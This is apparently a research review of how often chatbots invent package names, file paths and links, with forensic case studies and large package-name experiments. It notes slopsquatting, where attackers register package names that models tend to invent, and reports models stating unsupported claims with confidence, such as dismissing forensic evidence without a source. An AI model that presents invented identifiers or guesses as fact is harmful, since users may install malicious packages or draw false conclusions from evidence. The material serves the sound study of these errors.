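# Invented tool names, dead links and wrong file paths in chatbot answers to technical questions: how often they occur and how to detect them

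## What counts as a fabricated name or path, and why models produce them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. People ask them how to install a library, where an operating system keeps a log, or which option makes a command print its newest results first. A useful answer has to contain exact strings, but models sometimes produce strings that refer to nothing, such as the name of a library that nobody ever published or a Windows file path that no version has used. Researchers call this "hallucination", a term that also covers many other errors. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, use it for code that is syntactically correct but wrong in meaning, impossible to run or at odds with the request, and they acknowledge that it remains difficult to distinguish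 from an ordinary mistake. Invented names and paths are easier to identify than most hallucinations, because a lookup can often show whether they exist.

Take a short answer to the question of how to read the System event log, where Windows records driver failures, restarts and the like:

> The command `wevtutil qe System /c:20 /rd:true /f:text` shows the last twenty entries. The log is the file `C:\Windows\System32\winevt\Logs\System.evtx`, and Windows keeps its size limit under `HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Services\EventLog\System`. To parse a copy in Python, you can run `pip install python-evtx` and follow the linked usage page.

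The answer contains many identifiers, which are strings meant to pick out one existing thing. All of them are real, but the test for whether something exists depends on its type. The package `python-evtx` exists if it has an entry under that name in PyPI, Python's package registry. A package registry is a public catalogue of installable software, and the equivalents for JavaScript and Rust are npm and crates.io. The link exists if a server returns a page at its address. The option `/rd:true` exists if the copy of `wevtutil` on the reader's machine accepts it, and the file path exists if that machine's disk has a file there. The key path beginning with `HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE` exists if the Windows registry, the settings database inside Windows, contains that key. An examiner who opens a Windows registry file copied from a seized disk will not find `CurrentControlSet` in it, though, because Windows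 creates that key at start-up as a pointer to a numbered one such as `ControlSet001`.

Whether a name or path exists therefore depends on where and when it is used. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands in a software project. It defines an action as bad if any condition the action takes for granted, such as a folder containing a certain file, is false in the workspace just before the action. One of the paper's agents imported `textual.src` in a project where `textual` was a folder inside `src`. The same line would have worked if `src` had been inside `textual`. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) collects release dates along with package names, so it is possible to list the packages that existed on any given day.

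### Three ways for an identifier to be bad

A fabricated identifier matched nothing that existed when the model wrote the answer. A stale identifier once worked but no longer does. A misdirected identifier exists but leads to something other than what the answer says. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gives an example of misdirection in which the model MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pip install pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but the `pywfm` on PyPI is an unrelated machine-learning wrapper from 2015.

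A fabricated name or path differs from a bug. To tell them apart, Dasu and colleagues ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it refers to. It could correct a wrong boundary in a sorting routine, because the algorithm is real, but it could repair an import of a nonexistent module only by importing something else.

Some names that look fabricated are real. The Python package `python-evtx` is installed under that name but imported in code as `Evtx`. An answer that writes `import Evtx` is therefore correct, and searching for "Evtx" on PyPI is the wrong way to check it. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, searched project repositories for such alternative names (a crate is Rust's word for a package), but they expect that they missed some and that their error rate is slightly too high as a result. Their definition of a "hallucinated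 crate" affects the rate more. About 45% of the ones they counted are real modules, such as `thread` in Rust's standard library, that the generated code treated as separate packages. Excluding these would cut the rate by nearly half.

Windows XP kept the same System log at `C:\Windows\System32\config\SysEvent.Evt`. That path is right in an answer about an XP machine but stale in one about Windows 11. Giving the current path for an XP machine is harder to classify. "Misdirected" is probably the best label, because the path is real but the answer applies it to the wrong system.

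A lookup returns the same "not found" result for a web page deleted last year as for an address that never existed. Only a historical record, such as an archived copy, can distinguish the stale link from the fabricated one, and a study without such records counts them together. A name that matched nothing when the model wrote it may also match something a month later. Attackers can cause this by registering a harmful package under a name that models tend to invent, a practice known as slopsquatting.

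The path `C:\Users\username\Documents` doesn't exist on most machines, but it isn't fabricated, because "username" is a placeholder and the path isn't presented as an existing folder. A program may miss this, though a person would recognize it immediately.

That matters for existence checks, which test whether an identifier matches anything in a catalogue, on a server or in a file system. `pywfm` passes such a check and the placeholder fails it, and both results are misleading. A check's recall is the share of bad identifiers it catches, its false alarm rate is the share of good ones it wrongly flags, and its precision is the share of flagged ones that are bad. Precision depends heavily on how rare bad identifiers are. If 40 of 1,000 identifiers are bad, a check with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate catches 36 bad ones and flags 48 good ones, so its precision is 36/84, or 43%.

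### Why models produce them

A model builds its answer a few characters at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. This process does not include looking anything up. A chatbot may also have a search tool or a command line, but using it is an extra step.

When a model writes `pip install` in an answer about a file format, the probable continuations follow common naming patterns, such as "py" plus the format, "python-" plus the format, or the format plus "parser". Which of these names belongs to a published package is largely arbitrary, so the model has little basis for choosing the right one unless its training text mentioned that package often enough. Models can produce false Windows paths in the same way, by combining a familiar root, a plausible subfolder and a file name with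 the right extension.

The invented names offer some support for this. Zheng and colleagues set aside the misused modules and found that 86% of the remaining occurrences were within five single-character edits of a real crate. In 33% of cases, the invented name lacked a hyphen that the nearest real name has. Neither figure is strong evidence, because package registries are so crowded that an invented name can be close to a real one by chance. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined 104 names that several models invent alike and found that 81 were within two edits of a name in PyPI or npm, so it counts only the 54 that are one edit away. Some of the Rust examples, such as `myenum` and `servicebuilder`, also look like types inside the generated program. Zheng and colleagues' parser treats whatever precedes a double colon as a crate, so it may have included them by mistake.

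Names that belong to other software ecosystems provide better evidence. Of the invented crates that Zheng and colleagues saw more than ten times, 39% echo another ecosystem, as `winuser` echoes the Windows programming interface. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was asked for Python packages that work with the European weather centre ECMWF. It listed the real `cffi` and `iris` alongside `ecmwfr`, which exists only as a package for the language R, and `pyeawr`, which does not exist for Python. The paper interprets the mixture as evidence that the model does not reliably distinguish valid names from invalid ones, and that ignorance is only part of the explanation. These explanations are inferred from finished names, because none of the studies examined a model's internal workings while it generated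 one.

Composition would do little harm if models also learned which compositions are real. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical reason why they often don't. Their proof concerns base models, which have gone through text prediction and no further training, and it starts from an easier task: given a statement, judge whether it is valid. Any language model can double as such a judge if one counts as valid whatever it gives a probability above a certain threshold. Hence, if judging is hard, generating cannot be easy:

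error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from actual frequencies. Erroneous statements usually far outnumber valid ones, and ordinary training pushes δ towards zero, so the first term dominates.

Misjudgement is worst for facts that follow no pattern. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item drawn will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

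The theorem assumes random answers, such as birthdays, but package names can be partly guessed from convention, so its numerical bound does not carry over to them. *Innovation* (2026) also points out that the earlier Kalai–Vempala framework, from which this work grew, has no separate notion of truth and counts anything that the source documents can contain as a "fact". By that standard, a dead link copied across many forums is a fact, and naming a real package that nobody wrote about is a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also hold that errors are inevitable only for base models, since a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise printed "I don't know" would make none.

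The qualitative prediction that models make more errors on rarer things holds for code. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) tested GPT-4o and a range of open models on calls to cloud services, and every model invented more when the call was rare. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) compared public libraries with code internal to a Huawei project. Four small models invented 12.75% of calls to the public libraries and 85.25% of calls to the internal code. The comparison used only 200 snippets and models that are now old, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Models should have similar trouble with projects published after their training data ends.

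Ignorance alone doesn't explain why a model answers at all. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found patterns in the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguish known subjects from unknown ones and affect whether the model answers. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and sorted the subjects by whether the answers were right. Some patterns appeared almost only with known subjects, and others almost only with unknown ones. When the researchers amplified the "unknown" pattern in the smaller model's chat version, it refused nearly every one of 100 questions. Amplifying the "known" pattern made it invent facts about a player who does not exist.

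The signal is less reliable for some wrong answers, however. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates wrong answers about subjects that the model barely represents from those that rest on a strong but false association, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. In a Llama model, detectors told wrong answers from right ones with scores of 0.86 to 0.93 for the unfamiliar subjects but 0.48 to 0.69 for the false associations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model was trained to decline to answer, its refusal rate was 82% for the unfamiliar subjects and 33% for the false associations.

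Neither team used software names, so applying their findings to technical answers is conjecture. An obscure package should resemble the unfamiliar subject, but a Windows registry path may be more like the Obama case. The key `ProfileList`, which records user profiles, is under `Microsoft\Windows NT\CurrentVersion`. A model that placed it under the equally familiar `Microsoft\Windows\CurrentVersion` might show no internal sign of doubt.

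Benchmark scoring also rewards guessing. After training models to predict text, developers train them further and compare them on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the average score only when confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.9, the deduction is 9 points and the same 10% guess scores −8 on average.

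In a controlled test reported in *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on general-knowledge questions with a reward that scored answers only as right or wrong. Both models stopped declining altogether, but the effect on errors depended on how often each had declined before. Qwen2.5-7B had declined 32.5% of the questions, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B had declined only 6%, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it also learned to answer better. When the reward ranked declining above a wrong answer, Llama's errors dropped to 11.5%, but its correct answers fell from 56.3% to 34.9%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a milder trade-off with a reward that credits stated uncertainty, where most of the questions Qwen3-8B learned to decline were ones it would have got wrong.

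*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the confidence target on a small Qwen model. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined increased from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The rewards therefore affect how readily a model guesses. The experiments used trivia, mathematics and science questions, so they did not test whether rewards account for much of the fabrication of package names or file paths.

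### Counting by mention and by answer

Studies report two different rates. The rate per mention is the share of all identifiers of one kind in the answers that are fabricated. The rate per answer is the share of answers that contain at least one fabricated identifier. If each of *n* identifiers in an answer is bad with probability *r*, independently of the others, then

rate per answer = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

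If each identifier in an answer independently has a 4% chance of being fabricated, about a third of answers with ten identifiers will contain at least one fabrication (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%).

That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Without it, the rate per mention tells us only that the rate per answer lies between 4%, if every answer were either wholly sound or wholly invented, and 40%, if no answer contained more than one bad identifier.

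Shan and colleagues counted errors both per tool call and per agent run, which correspond to counting per identifier and per answer. Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (7.9%) assumed something false about the workspace. Runs averaged about 27 calls, so if errors were independent, roughly 90% of runs would have contained at least one. Only 43.9% did (1,931 of 4,398). Variation in run length lowers the expected share somewhat, but not nearly that far. The errors therefore cluster within runs, and affected runs averaged 5.3 bad calls when the agent failed its task and 3.1 when it succeeded.

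Fabrications can occur together because a model that accepts one false premise generates other false details to fit it. Dasu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 how to use `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package they had made up, and the model supplied an install command, a usage example and a set of configuration options. Errors about an obscure tool also share a cause, since training data that contains little about the tool probably contains as little about its options and manual. In the same experiment, the choice of question explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice among 17 models explained 15%.

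## Case studies by digital forensic examiners

Digital forensic examiners recover evidence from computers and phones. They need to know where Windows or an application leaves traces (artefacts) and which tool can read them, so they ask chatbots for file paths and tool names, which models tend to invent. In *ChatGPT for Digital Forensic Investigation*, Scanlon, Breitinger and colleagues (2023) put such questions to ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They knew of no earlier research on language models in their field. They checked the answers against the facts where they could and otherwise relied on their own experience. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how often current models make the same mistakes.

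In one conversation, the researchers asked ChatGPT how to tell whether a particular user had run a file on a Windows 10 machine. Its first answer was sensible, naming the Security log's process-creation events, the prefetch files that Windows writes to speed up program launches, the UserAssist registry keys and file system metadata. The researchers then asked three times whether there were other artefacts to consider. The last reply included links to tools, some of which worked while others returned "not found" errors. Two of the dead links were for "SuperFetch Parser" and "ShimDBExtractor", which ChatGPT attributed to Eric Zimmerman, a well-known author of free forensic software. Neither tool was on Zimmerman's GitHub page. Zimmerman does publish PECmd, which reads prefetch files, and SDB and AppCompatCacheParser, which read two kinds of Windows compatibility data.

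Unlike PECmd, both invented names follow a common pattern of combining a real Windows feature with a word for the tool's function. The damage was small, since an examiner loses a few minutes to a dead link.

The wrong file paths were more serious. Posing as investigators, the researchers asked where a Windows computer keeps the settings and local data of Google Drive, Dropbox and Amazon's S3 storage. Some of the paths in the answers were right, some resembled real ones and some led nowhere. Scanlon and colleagues do not report how many of each there were, or whether the wrong ones had ever been correct. Some may have been out of date, because Google replaced its Backup and Sync program with Drive for desktop in 2021, the year GPT-4's training data ended. Drive for desktop keeps its data in `AppData\Local\Google\DriveFS` instead of `AppData\Local\Google\Drive`.

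ChatGPT did much better on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and its command-line version tshark. It gave correct tshark commands for filtering traffic, explained their output accurately and pointed to the right settings in Wireshark's menus. Scanlon and colleagues found that answers became less reliable as scenarios became more specialised. They suggest that the small forensic community has produced relatively little text for models to learn from. Wireshark's wide use among network engineers fits that explanation, but the study didn't test it.

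### Why a wrong path can look like a negative finding

A wrong path in a forensic examination may cause no error, whereas an installer given a wrong package name usually stops and reports that it found no such package. Examiners often filter a list of several hundred thousand files by path, or run a script that copies whatever it finds in a given folder. If the folder doesn't exist, they get an empty result, just as they would from the right folder if the suspect had never used the program.

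Wrong Windows registry keys are especially likely to mislead examiners, because a missing key can itself be evidence. Windows and its applications create many keys only when someone first uses a feature. An examiner who finds no entries under `USBSTOR`, where Windows records USB storage devices, may conclude that nobody connected a USB drive. If a chatbot supplied the wrong key, its absence doesn't show whether anyone connected one.

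A little probability shows how much an empty result is worth. Suppose that a trace exists with probability *p* and that the path is right with probability *q*, independently of each other. Suppose also that a search in the right place always finds the trace and a search in the wrong place never does. After an empty result,

probability that the trace exists = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose the starting probability *p* is 0.5. An empty result lowers it to zero if the path is certainly right (*q* = 1), to 17% if the path has an 80% chance of being right, and to 33% if that chance is 50%. An examiner who trusts the path without checking it is assuming that *q* is 1.

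The mistake is also hard to notice afterwards. The examiner, and probably the defence, will look again at a file that might convict someone, but nobody has much reason to return to an empty folder. An examiner could expose the error by trying the path on a test machine where the program has left known traces, but would first have to doubt the path.

Omitting a location has much the same effect as getting it wrong. In the conversation about running a file, ChatGPT didn't mention Amcache or Shimcache, two standard Windows records of programs, until the researchers had asked twice for more artefacts. Scanlon and colleagues warn that an examiner who didn't already know about such artefacts might miss them.

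A model can also dismiss evidence that the examiner has already found. The *DFIR+AI Primer* from Cyber Triage, a maker of forensic software, describes an exchange about Windows shortcut files that carried the hostname `co1bld`. Claude said this was a standard name on Microsoft's internal build machines and the files were not suspicious. When asked for a reference, it said it had none and had relied on what seemed like plausible pattern-matching. The explanation may still be true, but the company found nothing online to support it and kept flagging the files.

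### Forensic evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since run larger forensic tests, but few of them score individual names or paths that a model produces from memory.

The closest study is *ForensicLLM* (2025), which counts citations. Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions and answers drawn from 1,082 forensic papers, and gave it excerpts from those papers when it answered. In 300 of 2,244 test answers (13%), the model cited a source whose title and authors both failed to match the excerpts. This figure is not a fabrication rate, because a citation of a real paper outside the excerpts would count as a mismatch, and the study counted 119 citations as correct when only the authors matched.

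Sharma and colleagues also had 32 people, most of them with forensic experience, question three versions of the model. Of 157 usable questions, 80 concerned artefacts or evidence, and one asked where an iPhone 11 running iOS 13 keeps its Telegram and WhatsApp chats. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so a wrong path could lower the rating but wasn't counted separately. They made ten reports of cited papers they couldn't find online. Many gave the citations a neutral rating, which the researchers attributed to reluctance to look them up. One participant traced a technical error to the cited paper, which had itself described the tool wrongly.

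Two other studies score individual items, but the items come from evidence that the researchers gave the model. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026), GPT-4 extracted 42 items, such as email addresses and phone numbers, from 2,000 database rows taken from a Samsung phone, and 40 were correct. The file paths were already in the rows, so the model did not have to recall them. The paper also reports that the model found 100% of the relevant evidence, but the calculation assumes that it missed nothing, and an examiner worried about a false "nothing found" would want to test that assumption. In one worked example, the raw record contains `heisenbergercarro@gmail.com`, but the model's cleaned-up version is `heisenbergcarro@gmail.com`, with the highest possible confidence score. Both spellings appear elsewhere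 in the paper, so this may be only a typing error, but in a real case it could send an investigator to the wrong account.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, had Gemini, Llama and Qwen each write reports on two Android cases from a fixed package of evidence. They split the six reports into 612 claims and found that the evidence did not support 163 of them (27%). In the first case, all three models recovered all 27 facts that belonged in the report, but Gemini gave valid references to the underlying records in only 168 of the 189 places that needed one, Qwen in 145 of 189 and Llama in none of 135. A failed reference was not necessarily invented, and the ranking could easily change because each model wrote only one report per case. In the second case, the researchers had ruled that there was nothing to report, but the models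 made 65 claims, 38 of them unsupported.

Most of the other benchmarks score whole outputs:

- Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDFBench 1.0*, automate the US standards institute NIST's tests of forensic software, so that they can also grade code written by models. The Windows registry tests supply a file and score what the program recovers from it. A script that relied on an invented path or library would do badly, but the score wouldn't reveal the cause. Wickramasekara and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark of multiple-choice questions, puzzles and disk searches that sorts outputs into correct, skipped, wrong and syntax errors.
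- *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset for evaluating LLM-based digital forensic timeline* (2025) recommends BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference text. These are poor measures for paths. If a twenty-word sentence gives one folder wrongly, 95% of its words can still match.
- *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests 11 models on 229 investigative questions about 25 security incidents, so its unit is the question.
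- *SecRespond* (2026) gives 23 models the disk snapshots of ten hacked cloud machines and grades their reports and repair plans. No model found and fixed everything on any machine. The models reliably uncovered problems that security alerts had pointed to, but struggled to search the disk for intrusions that had raised no alert.

A model that never searches a location also finds nothing there, so the *SecRespond* finding is relevant to the danger of an empty result even though it involves no false paths.

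Cyber Triage's *DFIR+AI 2026 Challenge Winners* discusses 12 contest submissions from people who had used AI in investigations. In one, Google's Gemini took "DC" to mean a domain controller, the server that manages logins on a Windows network, when it referred to the Windows XP recycle bin, where a file deleted from drive C gets a new name beginning "Dc". In another, Claude wrote a program to decode a drone's files after seeing only four of the more than 80 relevant files. The program placed the drone over the Strait of Hormuz, where it had never flown, and Claude attributed other errors to GPS jamming. Claude got the location right after one of the organisers gave it all the relevant files.

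Direct access to the evidence can also help a model find where data is stored. In a student's submission to the same contest, the user wanted an operating system time for which the forensic software had no ready-made entry, so the model searched the Windows registry itself and found it.

In 2026 the training organisation SANS ran a contest for AI agents that investigate hacked computers. The rules required each of the 291 entries to trace every finding to a specific artefact, file, offset or log entry. This should stop an agent from reporting a file that doesn't exist, but it can't reveal evidence the agent missed by searching in the wrong place, because there is no finding to trace. One judge ran the winning agent on a test disk and reported that it identified 119 of 143 artefacts of compromise, missing 24 (17%).

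### The missing error rate

No published study appears to have measured how often models give wrong Windows registry keys or system file locations, either per mention or per answer, and the case studies can't supply those rates. A single case can show that a model can invent a forensic tool, and it lets an examiner see what the error looks like and work out its consequences. Measuring a rate requires counting all the names and paths in the answers, right and wrong, and choosing the questions without regard to how they would turn out. Scanlon and colleagues chose their experiments to highlight ChatGPT's strengths, limitations and dangers, and found that a small change in wording could produce a very different answer.

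Their good results have the same limitation. Even if they had tested 20 independent tshark commands and found them all correct, the true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 14%. A model with that error rate would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

In one case study, ChatGPT answered the same question 100 times. It had to name the record type of a network packet that exploited Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. It answered "change cipher spec" 80 times, "handshake" 19 times and "alert" once, but never gave the right answer, "heartbeat". The 100% error rate applies only to that packet. Still, the result shows that a model can repeat the same wrong answer most of the time, so an examiner can't confirm a file path just by asking again.

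Unnoticed errors are a further problem. The user who submitted the "DC" example had checked Gemini's output, but Cyber Triage notes that the judges couldn't know how many other submissions contained errors the entrants had missed. Another entrant tried to validate the AI's results against a file from the same forensic software, so an error in the software would have appeared in both.

An expert witness currently has no error rate to cite for file paths that a chatbot generates without looking them up. This matters in court because, as Sharma and colleagues note, a known error rate is one of the Daubert criteria, which US courts use to judge scientific methods. At the DFRWS USA conference, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) held a working session for practitioners on how error rates and hallucinations translate into conclusions that survive scrutiny.

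Much of the material for measuring how often chatbots give wrong file paths already exists. The Artifact Genome Project is a reviewed collection of digital artefacts, with a field for where each was found. It held 1,126 file artefacts and 211 Windows registry artefacts when Sharma and colleagues used it in building their model. Researchers could ask chatbots for those locations and check every path against the collection. They would have to specify the version of Windows and of the application in each question.

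## Experiments that check thousands of package names

Invented package names are much easier to count than invented file paths, because PyPI and npm make the names of all their packages public and a program can look up every name in an answer without an expert. Researchers put thousands of programming questions to a model, extract the package names from its answers and look each one up. The rate per mention is the share of mentions that match no listed package. The researchers have to decide which questions to ask, what counts as a package name and which list to check it against, and those decisions can change the result as much as the choice of model does.

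### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large experiment of this kind, which tested 16 models on Python and 14 of those on JavaScript. Three were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The other 13 were open models, which anyone can download and run, such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow. For the rest, the researchers had Llama 2 turn official descriptions of popular packages into coding tasks. Each model answered about 19,200 questions in each language it was tested on, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

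The package names in those samples were hard to find. The researchers ignored import statements because import names can differ from install names. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so the researchers queried the model twice more for each sample, asking which packages the code needed and which would help with the original question. They then compared all the names with lists of PyPI and npm packages from 10 January 2024.

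The models gave 2.23 million names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the list. These included 205,474 distinct names. The rate per mention averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, 26.12% and 35.71%. Most of these names came from direct requests for packages, which a user who only wants working code might never make. The request about the original question required the reply to begin with a package name, although many Stack Overflow questions need no package.

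Spracklen and colleagues tested whether models repeat invented names by taking 500 questions that had produced one and asking each question ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Many invented names therefore recur consistently, which makes them more useful to an attacker than random errors would be.

Some of that stability may come from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks among the probable continuations of a text. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package names at a temperature of 0.01, where a model almost always picks the most probable continuation. If they kept that setting for the repeat test, people using a chatbot at the more usual 0.7 to 1 would probably see less repetition.

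Higher temperatures produced more invented package names in the models examined closely. The OpenAI models got only slightly worse between 0 and 1, but at the maximum of 2, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its packages and GPT-4 invented 8.9%. The open models allow temperatures up to 5, where they named more invented packages than real ones. Discarding improbable continuations before the model picks one didn't help, and the average rate rose slightly. That fits the repetition result, since an invented name can be the most probable one. Zheng and colleagues found that temperature had no clear effect for Rust.

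Most of the invented names weren't misspellings of real ones. Of 76,489 distinct invented Python names, 13% were within two single-character edits of a real package name, 38% were three to five edits away and 49% were six or more away. That puts 51% within five edits, compared with 86% in the Rust result, but Zheng and colleagues counted every occurrence of a name, while Spracklen and colleagues counted each distinct name once. Some of the invented Python names (8.7%) belong to real JavaScript packages. Only 133 had been on PyPI between 2020 and 2022 and had since disappeared.

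Spracklen and colleagues also tested ways to reduce invented package names in two open models. Adding descriptions of relevant real packages to each question cut DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 12.2% and CodeLlama 7B's from 26.3% to 13.4%. Further training on the valid answers cut DeepSeek's rate to 2.7% and CodeLlama's to 10.3%, but DeepSeek then solved only 25% of a standard set of programming problems, down from 51%. A newer training method that penalises only the invented names within an answer may avoid this drop. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reduced invented names by 88% without lowering coding scores.

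### The 2026 replication

In April 2026 Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, put the same questions to five newer models. Each model answered nearly 40,000 questions once, for a total of 199,840 answers. The fourth version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, from November 2026, replaces every figure in the earlier versions and gives these results, in percent:

| Model | Rate per mention | Rate per answer | Python, per mention | JavaScript, per mention | Questions refused |
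|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 31.51 |

The rates per mention for Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are too close to rank. Haiku has a lower rate than Sonnet, the larger model in the same family, and Churilov has no explanation for this.

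All five rates per mention fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2%. Churilov concludes that the newer models are about where the commercial ones were in 2024, and that the gap between open and commercial models has closed at this level, since the open model DeepSeek V3.2 has a rate similar to the others. The first conclusion needs some qualification because the 3.59% is GPT-4 Turbo's rate in Python alone. Between the three GPT models tested in 2024 and the five newer models, the average rose from 4.5% to 5.3% in Python but fell from 6.0% to 2.4% in JavaScript.

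However, Churilov also used a different method, taking names from install commands and import statements and asking no follow-up questions, so the two experiments didn't count quite the same thing. This matters for two results that came out the opposite way in 2026.

Invented package names are now more common in Python than in JavaScript for every model, whereas in 2024 the average rate was 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript. Churilov suggests that Python's naming habits are more varied and give a model more ways to build a plausible wrong name.

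The rates also differed by kind of question. In 2026 the tasks written by Llama 2 produced more invented package names than the Stack Overflow questions, with pooled rates of 4.79% and 5.44% for the two sets of written tasks and 2.28% and 3.10% for the two sets from Stack Overflow. Churilov thinks the written tasks may stray further from what models saw in training. But in 2024 the same tasks had produced lower rates than the Stack Overflow questions in 29 of the 30 tests.

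The follow-up questions seem a likelier reason for that reversal. If a model answers a Stack Overflow question without using a package, the answer adds nothing to Churilov's count, whereas Spracklen and colleagues asked the model to name some packages anyway. These questions could have made JavaScript look worse in 2024, since a lot of browser code needs no package. But they can't explain all of the difference, because when the three GPT models wrote install commands without being asked in 2024, 8.2% of the JavaScript packages were invented (273 of 3,320), compared with 4.1% of the Python packages (258 of 6,313).

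Within each kind of question, the set based on what was popular in 2023 had a higher rate than the set based on earlier years. Spracklen and colleagues had found the same and attributed it partly to models having no information from after their training data ends. That explanation can hardly apply to models released in 2025 and 2026. Perhaps packages that became popular in 2023 appear less often in the training text than older ones.

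### Names that all five models invent

The five models invented 2,282 distinct names, and all five produced 104 of them, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These 104 names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. On average, two models shared about 22% of their combined invented names, and DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 34%. In the 2024 experiment, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one model, but that experiment had many more models and a far higher error rate.

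Churilov offers two explanations for the shared names. Models from different companies learn from similar public text, including tutorials that call a package by an informal name. The models may also extend the same naming conventions too far. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of four companies' models. The model fees for the whole experiment were only about $1,160.

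Some of the npm names are safe to print because they belong to a scope, a prefix that only its owner can publish under. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`, which doesn't exist, next to `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does. The four shared names under `@ember/` account for 148 of the 209 mentions of shared npm names, but some of those mentions may be correct code. The web framework Ember supplies modules such as `@ember/service` inside its main package, so an Ember project can import them correctly, and only an attempt to install one separately would fail. Churilov corrected for import names only in Python, so the npm count may include such imports.

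### How refusals move the two rates apart

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest rate per answer. The main reason is that it refused 31.51% of the questions. A refusal contains no package names, so it has no effect on the rate per mention. It still counts as an answer, and an answer without names can't contain an invented one, so every refusal lowers the rate per answer:

rate per answer = (1 − refusal rate) × rate among the questions actually answered

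GPT-5.4-mini answered 68.5% of the questions and had a bad-package rate of 3.14% among those, which gives an overall rate of 2.15%. Leaving out refusals would move it from first place to third, behind Haiku at 2.4% and DeepSeek at 2.7%, and ahead of Sonnet at 3.4% and Gemini at 3.7%. The rate among answered questions is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know how often a reply will contain a bad package, because a refusal is obvious and gives the developer nothing to install.

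"Refusal" here covers empty replies and replies of "none", as well as cases where the model declined to answer. Spracklen and colleagues had told models to reply "None" if a question needed no code. If Churilov kept that instruction, some of the refusals were correct answers.

Every model's rate per answer is lower than its rate per mention because many answers in this experiment named no package and so couldn't include an invented one. Refusals don't explain the difference. Dividing the number of invented mentions by the rate per mention gives the total number of names, which averages between 0.5 and 0.9 per answer, depending on the model.

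### Errors that had inflated the rates by a fifth

The first three versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62 to 6.10% and 127 shared names. Those figures are withdrawn. The analysis behind them used package lists saved in 2025, before the experiment, and treated the import names of real packages as install names.

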